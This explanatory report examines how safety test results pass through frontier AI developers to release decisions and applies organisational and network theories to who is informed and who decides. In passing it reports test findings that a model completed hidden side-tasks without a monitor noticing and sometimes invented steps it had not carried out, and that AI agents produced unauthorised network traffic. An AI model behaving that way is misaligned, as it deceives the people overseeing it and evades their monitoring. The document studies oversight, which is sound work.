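# Who sees safety test results, who decides on release and who holds safety roles inside AI developers

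## From test result to release: the steps and the people

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before a developer releases a new model to the public, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users. It is then mostly up to the developer to judge whether the test results and the safeguards around the model are good enough for release. Independent evaluators can examine a model and warn about it, but they cannot stop its release, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

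Many people inside a developer are involved between test result and release, and information, decision rights and roles are divided unevenly among them. Information means access to the results, whether as raw test transcripts or a one-page summary. Decision rights are recognised powers to approve a release, delay it, attach conditions or refuse it. Roles are the jobs and committee seats that bring information or decision rights, such as evaluation engineer, head of safety or company director. A role can bring a lot of information but very little power to decide, or the reverse. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar distinction for society as a whole, between the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. They argue that no structure currently connects the people who hold them.

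### One model, step by step

Training a model produces a series of saved copies, called checkpoints or snapshots, which staff can test long before anybody proposes a release. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it tested several snapshots and based its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Some copies, called "helpful-only" versions, have no safeguards and are meant to answer requests that the public version would refuse, so testers can see what the model is able to do.

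Automated tests come first. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, run to judge its risks. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for structured tests of capability in a given domain, and warns that evaluations vary greatly in cost and strength of evidence. Evaluation engineers write and run these tests, and they and their close colleagues see the scores first. The engineers can fix a faulty test, rerun it or raise an alarm, but in this example someone else decides whether to stop the training run. Real developers sometimes give that power to less senior staff. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring of the model's internal use that pages staff who can halt a workload.

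In the next step, biologists, chemists and security specialists probe the model by hand, and trials measure how much it improves people's work. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours to devise ways of building resistance to engineered pathogens, to see whether such teams could match world-leading specialists. Independent experts graded the results. An expert on a panel like this produces detailed information about one subject and may never learn how the model did on the others. The staff who coordinate the panels see results across subjects and choose what to pass on. Some of the experts are outsiders with pre-release access, which means they can use a model or see its evaluation results before the model is released to the public.

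Meanwhile, the developer may already be using the model internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that outsiders can also use but that do sensitive work in-house, such as generating training data or evaluating other models. They define internal deployment by the task instead. This section uses the term loosely to mean use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, often before public release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according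 to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

Who has access to the model at this stage also determines who learns about it. Because developers publish so little about who gets access, Stix and colleagues imagine three arrangements, in which the whole company, selected teams, or only a few leaders have access.

Internal deployment needs a separate decision, made earlier and by fewer people than the decision to release a model publicly. Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic had previously let staff use a model snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early results for Mythos Preview worried the company enough that for 24 hours it kept the model out of the tools in which it could act on internal systems. According to the model's system card, a small group from the alignment, interpretability and security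 teams ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. (Alignment work concerns whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and interpretability work examines its internal computations.) The group combined its findings into a single recommendation, research leaders reviewed it, and wider internal use began on 24 February 2026. OpenAI later adopted a similar process for GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

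Somebody now has to turn the imaginary model's test scores, expert reports and weeks of internal use into a risk write-up. At Anthropic, subject experts document their findings, colleagues comment, and the material goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy. The officer determines what the new results mean for the company's overall assessment of risk. The writers know most of the detail, but from this step on their readers see mainly what the writers selected.

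A committee of senior staff reads the write-up. It can ask for more tests or stronger safeguards, and it can recommend for or against release. Whether its recommendation is binding depends on the developer. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's committee, the Safety Advisory Group, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends removing that power.

Executives then decide what to do, and they have more options than releasing or withholding the model. Developers also use evaluation results to decide whether to add safeguards, restrict access, delay or investigate further, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners for defensive security work, and stated that its safety policy had not required the restriction. According to OpenAI's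 *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, then limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. In both cases, test scores alone could not determine what executives should do.

The board then receives notice, usually in a short paper or briefing that managers prepare. If notice comes before launch, directors can still ask questions or press for a delay, but afterwards they can only inquire or hold the executives to account.

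In practice, outside review overlaps with the earlier steps, though most diagrams place it near the end. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for cyber risk, loss of control, weapons risks and manipulation, and used their results in its own assessment. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside testers' input contributed to the launch decision. These reviewers can report their findings to the developer, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

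The public can read the test results in the system card, a document that the developer publishes with a model and that also describes the model's abilities and safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes system cards from risk reports, which cover all its models together and appear on a separate schedule. Readers of a system card can criticise the developer or decline to use the model, and a regulator may open an inquiry, but by then the developer has already decided to release the model.

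In practice, people go back to earlier steps because of test results, and a new snapshot can make an old result out of date. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. An engineer or a middle manager may make such a choice without thinking of it as part of a release decision.

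### Seeing, deciding and holding the job

The mismatch between access to test results and authority over release is clearest when comparing the evaluation engineer with the director. The engineer may have read every transcript in which the model misbehaved but have no say over its release. The director may be able to delay the launch, but based on a two-page summary that mentions none of those transcripts. Giving either of them more access does not give them more authority, or the reverse.

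Other combinations of role, information and decision rights are just as possible. Members of a purely advisory committee have a safety role and good information, but someone else makes the final decision. A staff member who answers a monitoring alert may be able to stop one task immediately but know nothing about the launch plans. A head of safety can lack both information and a decision right, and hear about a release date from colleagues in the product team. Outside testers often know one part of the model very well but do not learn what the developer's own tests found.

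People with no safety role can have the most important information. At Anthropic, the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic attributed this partly to the design of the check. Its automated tests did not imitate very long working sessions well, and many of the worst behaviours were so rare that finding them took a large number of transcripts. The company also described a conflict between limiting the model to a small group and trying it in the variety of settings found in ordinary use. The right people did the formal testing, but they had less to look at than the internal users who came after them.

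### Why the order matters

Ziosi and colleagues note that small differences in the wording of a prompt or in the technical set-up can change the result of an evaluation considerably. A test can also understate a model's abilities by giving it too few attempts or poor tools. The first person to see a surprising result therefore has to decide whether it reflects the model or the test. Asking for a retest is often correct, but it also gives that person influence, because nobody higher up need know about the first result until the retest is done.

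In Astra's case, retesting strengthened the warning. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so they built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Together with tests by experts, this evidence led OpenAI to place Astra at "Critical", a threshold in its safety policy that no earlier model had reached. But a manager who disliked an alarming score could also keep ordering new versions of the test until one produced a lower score. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two cases apart unless the developer published every run.

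The people who first see a problem may also not understand it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but its wider significance became clear only through an audit in July. Errors can also survive every stage of review. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and corrected some of its scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, on 22 September, after finding that it had set up the evaluation wrongly.

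Whoever summarizes test results also shapes how readers interpret them. The group that checked Mythos Preview reported no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Its tests had also shown that the snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. Both parts of this were accurate, but an executive who read only the recommendation would have been less worried than one who read the findings, even if nobody had concealed anything.

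Safety problems are harder to act on when they are found late. A warning at the first checkpoint might lead to a change in training. By the time an internal user reports a problem, the developer may have built tools around the model, briefed partners and set a launch date, all on the assumption that the model is safe. Anthropic acknowledged that when it first used early versions of Mythos Preview internally, it was unaware of the level of risk they posed, and that it discovered some oversights in its testing only late in the process.

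### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders can study these arrangements through developers' written policies, system cards and risk reports, interviews, surveys and workforce data, documented cases in which a dispute or accident exposed internal events, and reports by inspectors whom a developer has let in. Insiders wrote very little of this material at the time of a decision. Charnock and colleagues list reasons why developers might withhold such records: they could reveal research strategy to competitors, help attackers get around safeguards, or damage the company's reputation. The law does not fill this gap. California requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not specify what they should disclose about the internal deployments themselves. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that drug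 companies, by contrast, must give the US regulator detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. System cards help, but developers write them and publish them after the decision is made. Internal messages usually come out because something went wrong, and outsiders have almost no records of uneventful releases to compare them with.

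## What theories of organisations predict about who is told and who decides

Organisation theorists have long studied why the people who know most about a product often have little say in what happens to it. Economists have modelled the problem mathematically, while sociologists and management researchers have studied accidents and interviewed employees. None of this work is about AI developers, so any prediction about them is an inference from other settings. Outsiders see few records of how a developer reached a release decision, but the theories can still help them identify which records would favour one explanation over another.

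### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over it. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but usually won't if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over company boards, that top executives may dominate those boards, and that these executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

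In their mathematical model, a superior holds formal authority, and a subordinate looks into several possible projects and recommends one. In an AI developer, the projects could be different plans for a new model, such as a public release, a release to a few partners or another month of safety work. At first neither person can tell the projects apart. Both investigate, and working harder raises each person's chance of learning what every project would bring. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

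If the superior learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns them, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because she would otherwise have to choose without the facts. If neither learns them, they do nothing, because some project would be very damaging and they do not know which. The subordinate's choice prevails with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the superior learns the facts and e is the probability that the subordinate does. With E = 0.2 and e = 0.8, he decides in 64% of cases and she decides in 20%, although she has formal authority over every decision. In the remaining 16%, neither knows the facts.

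The model may not fit a developer in those last 16% of cases. In the model, doing nothing means that no project starts, but once executives have set a launch date, doing nothing could mean letting the launch go ahead.

How much the superior loses depends on how far she and the subordinate agree. The model measures their agreement by α, the share of her best possible gain that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. She expects to receive a share E + (1 − E)eα of that best gain, before any deduction for her own effort. With the same probabilities as before, this share is about 78% if α is 0.9 and 39% if α is 0.3. Rubber-stamping is therefore reasonable for a board that shares its executives' aims, but a board whose aims differ from theirs can lose much of its possible gain by it.

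If the board is the superior and the executives are the subordinates, the model predicts that directors who spend little time on test results will approve nearly every release that executives recommend, even if company rules let them veto it. Time pressure makes this more likely. In a version of the model with a deadline, the superior starts to investigate only when a proposal arrives, and each day of checking delays the income from the product. She checks less before approving a product that will become obsolete sooner. Aghion and Tirole give the example of directors who get involved only after they receive the documents and then usually have to approve the annual report for lack of time.

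In the model, the subordinate investigates less when the superior finds out more for herself, because he gains from his own investigation only when she does not know enough to overrule him. He investigates until the disutility of slightly more effort equals (1 − E)v, where E is the probability that she knows enough to overrule him and v is his private benefit from getting his way.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that the subordinate's marginal cost of effort is e times v, so that he chooses e = 1 − E. When E is 0.2, e is 0.8, as in the example above. If the superior raises her own chance of knowing the facts to 0.5, his falls to 0.5 as well. She now decides in 50% of cases, up from 20%, and he decides in 25%, but the chance that nobody knows the facts has risen from 16% to 25%.

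This result depends on the kind of work. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with cases such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. Safety testing includes both kinds. Checking whether staff ran a required test is like auditing accounts, while discovering unexpected behaviour in an AI model takes initiative. Stricter supervision should therefore lead staff to complete more of the required checks but discover fewer unexpected problems. The effect would be weaker for safety researchers who look for problems out of curiosity or to build a reputation, since the simple version of their model leaves out these motives.

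The subordinate can also choose whether to share background knowledge that would make his superior's own investigation easier. He benefits from sharing it only if β, the share of his private benefit that he can expect from the project she likes best, is greater than e, the probability that he knows the facts. If e is 80%, he will volunteer what he knows only if he expects her choice to give him more than 80% of what he wants. The best-informed staff therefore have the most to lose by briefing their superiors, unless they expect their superiors' choices to suit them.

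Aghion and Tirole suggest finding out who has real authority by using questionnaires, looking at who benefits from decisions, and seeing whose favour others in the organisation seek. They also suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. A board that has never blocked a release may therefore be powerless, or so powerful that executives bring it only plans they expect it to approve. A busy board that often changed release plans for reasons its executives had not supplied would count against their model. So would a safety team that found just as many unexpected problems after its managers began to check everything themselves.

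### Advice from people who want to launch

A superior who cannot investigate for herself has to decide how far to believe the people who brief her. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse a better-informed sender who reports to a receiver whose decision will affect them both. They show that if the two have different interests, the sender will report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The original proof contained mistakes, but Kono and Kandori (2021) proved the theorem correctly in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

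*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) works through the best-known case, which has a simple formula. Suppose a product team briefs a board on how ready an AI model is for release, on a scale from 0 (keep it in-house) to 1 (release it to everyone at once), with every value equally likely. The board wants the release to match the true value, while the team wants it wider by an amount b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and its own ideal. The team loses nothing by sending a message, whatever it says, and the board cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

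If the board believed every number the team reported, the team would add b to the true value. The board knows this, so it cannot believe an exact number. It can believe a rougher statement, such as "not ready", "nearly ready" or "ready", provided the team never gains by switching to a neighbouring statement. Each statement covers a range of true values, and the board responds by choosing the midpoint of that range. At the border between two ranges, the team must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so its ideal (the border value plus b) must lie halfway between them. Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it.

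If the lowest range has length x, then N ranges have a total length of Nx + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since x must be more than zero, N statements are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. For b = 0.05, three statements give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the team can make at most three believable statements. For b = 0.25, even two statements give exactly 1, so the board learns nothing from the briefing. A bias of 0.25 is not extreme. It means that the team would choose 0.75 where the board would choose 0.5.

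The ranges are also very uneven. With b = 0.05 and three statements, "not ready" covers values from 0 to about 0.13, "nearly ready" runs from there to about 0.47, and "ready" covers the rest, which is more than half the scale. A product team therefore gives the board more precise information when it admits to a serious problem than when it offers reassurance. The reverse is true of a safety team that always prefers a narrower release than the board does, which may help to explain why executives discount its alarms.

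The formula gives only the largest number of statements that could work. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that there is always an equilibrium in which the sender's words carry no information and the receiver ignores them, even when both want the same thing. A board and a safety team with identical aims could therefore fail to communicate if each expected nothing from the other.

The result changes when the board can check the evidence. Sobel describes senders who cannot lie but can leave things out. The sender with the best news shows it, the one with the next-best news then does the same to avoid looking worse, and so on, until the receiver assumes that any sender who stays silent has the worst news. On this reasoning, directors who can ask for raw transcripts should learn much more than directors who get a summary. But they have to know that the transcripts exist, because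 otherwise they cannot infer anything from not being shown them.

Some safety claims are also hard to prove. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can show that she plays at least at a certain level but not that she plays no better, since she may have played badly on purpose. Tests for dangerous abilities have the same problem, because weak testing can hide what an AI model can do. A developer that wants to release the model usually needs to show that an ability is absent, which is harder than showing that it is present.

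A board can also hear from more than one adviser. Lu (2017) studied a version of the model with several senders and found that the receiver does well to consult people with small and opposite biases, although it still does not learn the full truth. This supports hearing the heads of product and safety separately, as long as neither is too biased. Comparisons may also be more believable than absolute claims. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two goods who says only which one is better raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, because the buyer has no reason to doubt the ranking. Similarly, a product team that wants to launch everything could credibly tell the board which of two AI models worries it more.

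The theory would look wrong if product staff with a large stake in a launch regularly gave boards detailed assurances that nobody could check, the boards acted on them, and the assurances proved accurate. That could happen in practice, because the basic model covers a single conversation with no penalty for lying, while an executive who briefs the same directors every few months has a reputation to protect.

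### Warnings that get lost on the way up

Both economic models describe people who knowingly pursue their own interests. Warnings can also get lost without anyone intending it, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued after studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hond (2025) recounts in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had warned shortly before lift-off that the cold could endanger the O-rings, rubber seals in the boosters.

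The official inquiry and the press concluded that NASA managers under schedule and budget pressure had knowingly overridden the engineers. Vaughan (2015) explains the decision differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, she worked through the documentary record over ten years and rejected the idea of deliberate wrongdoing.

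One part of her explanation is the normalisation of deviance. Hond's article describes how engineers worked out what had gone wrong with the O-rings and fixed it, for example by adding heat-resistant putty as an extra seal. The shuttle kept coming back, so the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Every step seemed reasonable to the people who took it. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) applies the same idea to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after staff had grown used to foam striking the wing.

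The other part is structural secrecy, the way division of labour and hierarchy keep people from knowing what others know. Each team sees its own piece of the problem, and each manager passes on a shorter version of what came from below. In a summary for medical readers, AHRQ (2005), the US government's healthcare research agency, describes how knowledge was scattered among silos and how people played down or explained away unwelcome test results. In Vaughan's account, structural secrecy and a culture focused on production together allowed the engineers' habits of judgement to persist.

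A hierarchy can lose most warnings even when every manager passes on most of them and nobody acts in bad faith. Suppose a warning has to pass through four levels of management, and each level independently passes it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the top is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For 90% of warnings to arrive, each level would have to pass on more than 97%. Cutting the chain to two levels raises the figure from 41% to 64%, and adding a second, separate chain of four levels raises it to 65%. These figures overstate the loss if managers at every level tend to drop the same warnings, because a warning that gets past the first manager would then usually get past the rest.

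In a developer, structural secrecy would mean that executives did not know about doubts that were common knowledge two levels below them. Normalisation would show up over several generations of AI models. Staff would investigate a strange behaviour the first time, describe it as a known limitation the second time, and eventually stop measuring it, even though it had not become rarer. Outsiders could check for this by comparing how successive system cards describe the same behaviour. They could also ask whether staff must prove a model unsafe to stop its release or prove it safe to allow it. According to Hond's article, the Challenger engineers did not have enough data to persuade managers that the flight was unsafe, so lack of proof counted in favour of launching.

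Records showing that executives had read the detailed evidence, understood it and released the AI model anyway would count against this explanation. So would evidence that staff kept treating a recurring problem as seriously as they had at first. One problem with the theory is that researchers usually look for normalisation after a disaster, when it is obvious which anomaly was ignored. Engineers also get used to many anomalies that really are harmless, but researchers rarely study those cases.

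### Employees who keep quiet and committees that change little

Structural secrecy assumes that someone at least starts to pass the warning on. Morrison and Milliken (2000) argue in *Organizational silence* that employees in many organisations collectively withhold information about possible problems because they come to share a view of what happens to people who speak up. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, the two researchers single out the beliefs that speaking up would bring trouble and that it would make no difference. The article also cites a survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

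Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, point out that silence can make sense for an employee who expects a manager to react badly, even if it hurts the organisation. Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees from various industries, and 85% had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. That figure includes anyone who had felt this even once in their career, and 40 people cannot represent employees in general, let alone those at AI developers.

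If the only person who notices a problem is as likely as not to keep quiet, the chance that a warning gets through the four levels falls from the earlier estimate of 41% to about 20%. The theory predicts that staff at a developer will raise fewer concerns after they see a colleague punished for doing so, or after managers ignore an earlier warning. Anonymous reporting can help distinguish silence from structural secrecy. If staff are afraid to speak, an anonymous channel should bring out problems that managers have not heard about. If the problem is the number of levels, the channel will help only if it goes straight to the top. Silence would be a poor explanation if a developer's staff told their managers the same things they told an anonymous survey.

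Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, raise the possibility that a warning could reach the right committee and still change nothing. They argue that organisations adopt many departments and procedures because society expects them to, whether or not these help with the work. In one of their examples, companies need safety rules, departments and programmes to avoid accusations of negligence, and No Smoking signs whether or not anybody enforces them.

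Such structures can get in the way of the daily work, so organisations let the work depart from them, which the sociologists Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, goals become vague, and inspections turn into rituals. Outsiders such as trustees and government agencies often go along with this, accepting credentials and general statements at face value. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud, and think everyone's assumption of good faith may even be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best.

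If this is right, developers' safety policies and committees should look more alike than their actual release decisions do. Developers should also add new safety bodies after public criticism but be less willing to let inspectors see how those bodies work. Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling to be strongest where results are hard to judge, as in schools and research units, and weakest where customers can inspect the product. Developers do both kinds of work. Customers soon notice if an AI model writes bad code, but very few people outside the company can tell whether it is safe. A developer's safety procedures should therefore match practice less closely than its engineering procedures do.

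A developer following a procedure is weak evidence against the theory if it loses no money or time by doing so. Cases in which a safety committee caused such a loss are more useful. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra may be one, although the account of it comes from OpenAI.

### Decisions that move to the experts

Research on high-reliability organisations is more hopeful. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. The group found that rank mattered in routine work, but at busy or dangerous moments decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem. For example, a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck of an aircraft carrier can stop a landing. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe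 later called this shift in decision-making "deference to expertise". They also observed that such organisations treat small failures as signs of something worse, the opposite of what happened with the O-rings.

A developer that worked as a high-reliability organisation would let an evaluation engineer with an alarming result stop a training run or a launch, and executives would support the decision before they had a full report. OpenAI's system for Astra, in which staff who receive a monitoring alert can halt a workload, is a partial example, but halting one task is much less disruptive than stopping a release. If engineers had to wait for permission during an incident, or got into trouble for a false alarm, that would be evidence that the developer was not a high-reliability organisation.

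The comparison with aircraft carriers may not hold. Carrier crews carry out thousands of landings and see at once whether a decision was right, so everyone learns whose judgement to trust. A developer releases only a few major AI models a year, and harm from any of them may be slow to appear or hard to trace. Everyone on a flight deck also wants to avoid a crash, whereas reasonable people inside a developer disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

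### Where the theories conflict

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to let experts decide. Deferring to experts works well if they want what the organisation wants. But if product engineers know an AI model best, deferring to them gives the release decision to people who may be especially eager to launch it. Aghion and Tirole would still expect those engineers to investigate harder once the decision was theirs. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert also chooses what to learn. An expert who gets to decide finds out which action is best for himself and takes it. An expert who has to persuade somebody else knows that the listener will discount one-sided advice, and under some conditions this leads him to gather information that is equally useful to both. The superior then does better to keep the decision and ask for advice. Whether a developer should delegate the release decision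 therefore depends partly on whether its testers do too little work or look for the wrong things.

The theories also disagree about closer oversight. Directors who read raw test results would avoid both the vague briefings that cheap talk models predict and the loss of information as reports pass through a long chain of managers. But if directors used the results to overrule staff more often, Aghion and Tirole would expect staff to find out less, and Morrison and Milliken would expect staff to withhold more if they thought the directors would react badly. Meyer and Rowan add that inspection lowers morale because it suggests that people may not be acting competently or in good faith. A developer might avoid some of this by giving directors the raw results routinely, so that asking for them does not look like an accusation.

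The theories give different reasons for the same failure. Suppose an engineer finds a serious problem, the board never discusses it, and the developer releases the AI model on schedule. A manager may have cut the warning when shortening a report, the engineer may have been afraid to write it down, or a product team may have described it too vaguely to alarm anyone. Or the board may have had the full report and treated its review as a formality. A new reporting line would help with the first problem but not the last. To find out which occurred, an investigator would need the engineer's original note, every later version of it, and the board's papers and minutes.

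## What theories of social networks predict about who gets safety roles

Theories of authority and silence deal with people who already have their jobs, while network theories also help explain how people get them. A social network is a set of people and the ties between them, such as friendship, shared work or regular advice. Sociologists have used these ties to explain who hears about a job opening, whom an employer trusts with the job and whose ideas managers listen to. They developed the theories mostly by studying American workers and schoolchildren, so applying them to safety staff at AI developers is again an inference.

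### Who hears about a post

Granovetter (1973) argued in *The Strength of Weak Ties* that people often learn about jobs from people they hardly know. He defined the strength of a tie by how much time two people spend together, how close they feel, how much they confide in each other and what favours they exchange. In his argument, if Ana works closely with both Ben and Chloe, Ben and Chloe will probably meet, because both spend time with Ana and are likely to resemble her. Close ties therefore tend to form circles in which everyone hears the same news.

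Granovetter calls a tie a bridge if it is the only route between two people, and so between their circles. Bridges are nearly always weak ties. If Ana and Ben were close, Ana's other close contacts would soon get to know Ben, which would open a second route between them. News from outside a circle therefore usually arrives through an acquaintance.

Granovetter interviewed professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Among 54 who had found the job through a contact, 16.7% had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, 55.6% less often but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less. Many of the contacts were old college friends or former colleagues. But most people have more acquaintances than close friends, so acquaintances might supply most job news even if each was no more useful than a friend. Granovetter acknowledged this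 objection but had no data on how many acquaintances people had.

In 39.1% of cases the job changer heard about the job directly from an employer they already knew, and in another 45.3% they heard through one intermediary. The few who heard through longer chains were much less likely to have anyone recommend them. By the same reasoning, someone who reads about a safety post on a public job board knows as much about the vacancy as a former colleague of the team's head, but has nobody to recommend them.

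Interviews like these cannot show that weak ties cause people to find jobs. Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) had better evidence from experiments on LinkedIn, a professional networking site that recommends new connections to its members. In 2015 and 2019, the site randomly varied these recommendations, leading some members to form more ties with people who shared few of their contacts and others to form more ties with people who shared many. The 2015 experiment had over 4 million participants, who made 19 million new connections. The 2019 experiments had over 16 million participants and produced about 2 billion connections, more than 70 million job applications and 600,000 new jobs.

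The researchers counted a job as having come through a tie if one person worked at a company, the other joined it at least a year later, and the two had been connected for at least a year before that. They estimated the effect of a new tie using only differences in people's networks caused by the random variation, because sociable or ambitious people may both make more connections and find more jobs.

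In the LinkedIn data, weak ties helped more than strong ties in the experimental estimates, although simple correlations suggested the opposite. The chance that a new tie led to a job rose with the number of contacts the two people shared, up to about ten, and then fell. Among ties ranked by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest helped most. Weak ties also led to more job applications than strong ties in industries that use a lot of software, but the reverse was true in industries that use little.

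AI developers depend heavily on software, so the LinkedIn results suggest that acquaintances are an important route into ordinary jobs at these companies. Safety jobs may be different. The experiments did not record whether a contact had mentioned a vacancy or recommended anyone, and presumably few of the jobs they covered involved access to secret test results. An acquaintance can pass on news of a safety job but may not know the candidate well enough to vouch for them.

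### Who gets a hearing

In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) focuses more on the gaps between groups than on the strength of ties. People in the same group tend to know similar things and hold similar opinions, and they talk less to people outside it. Burt calls the resulting gaps structural holes. A broker, someone who links groups that otherwise have few ties, hears about problems and solutions earlier than colleagues and learns to explain one group's concerns to another.

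Burt measures how far a person lacks such opportunities with an index called network constraint:

C = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here i is the person, j is each of that person's contacts in turn, and q is each of the other contacts. The term p_ij is the share of i's time and energy that goes to j. The product p_iq p_qj adds the share that reaches j through q. Constraint is high when most of a person's contacts lead back to the same people.

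Suppose a safety researcher divides her time equally among an engineer, a company lawyer and an outside tester, giving each 1/3. If the three do not know one another, there are no indirect terms, and her constraint is 3 × (1/3)², or 0.33. If they all know one another and each divides their time equally among their contacts, including her, each contact counts for 1/3 + 2 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, and her constraint is 3 × (5/9)², or about 0.93. If only the engineer and the lawyer know each other, her constraint is about 0.61.

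Burt used the index to study managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. He asked each for one idea to improve the supply chain, and two senior managers rated the 455 replies without knowing who had written them. Both judges dismissed 43% of the ideas from managers with the most constrained networks, but only 14% of those from managers with the least constrained. They dismissed 47% of the ideas from the lowest-ranking managers and none from senior managers or executives, but senior people's ideas came first on the list, when the judges were less tired.

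Since the judges saw no names, simple favouritism towards well-connected colleagues cannot explain the difference. One judge said they had skipped ideas that were "too local in nature, incomprehensible, vague, or too whiny". An evaluation engineer who talks mainly to other evaluation engineers could have her ideas skipped for similar reasons. She might describe a faulty test in detail but forget to mention that the fault makes an AI model look safer than it is. A colleague who also deals with the product team would know to mention that first.

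Managers with less constrained networks also did better in their careers. On Burt's scale, which runs to 100, the estimated chance of a promotion or an above-average pay rise was 68% for a manager with a constraint of 10 and 28% for one with a constraint of 100. Burt did not assign networks at random, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Managers' ability may help them both attract contacts in other groups and win promotion.

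It is also unclear how well the constraint index measures structural holes. Johnson and Sasson (2026), in *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, simulated more than 80,000 networks and found that differences in constraint depended almost entirely on how many contacts people had and how evenly they divided their time among them, and hardly at all on whether those contacts knew one another. In data on American investment banks, constraint correlated at 0.992 with a simpler index that leaves out ties between contacts.

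A person's constraint score can be low just because they have many contacts, even if those contacts all know one another. For n such contacts, with ties of equal strength, constraint is (2n − 1)²/n³. Eleven of them give a score of 0.33, the same as three contacts who don't know one another. Johnson and Sasson take no position on whether Burt's theory is true, but Burt's results may show only that managers with many contacts did well. A study of an AI developer would do better to record which staff have contacts in which groups than to rely on a single score.

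### Links between a developer and its evaluators

An employee who deals with an outside evaluator is a broker in Burt's sense. The theory predicts that she will learn early what worries the evaluator, understand why its requests seem unreasonable to her colleagues, and have better ideas than most of them about how to test a model. It predicts that she will do well in her career only if the developer values such contact, as the electronics company mostly did. Even there, one manager told Burt that he did not want his staff to think about alternatives because it put him behind schedule. A developer that sees conversations with outsiders as a security risk may hold them against her.

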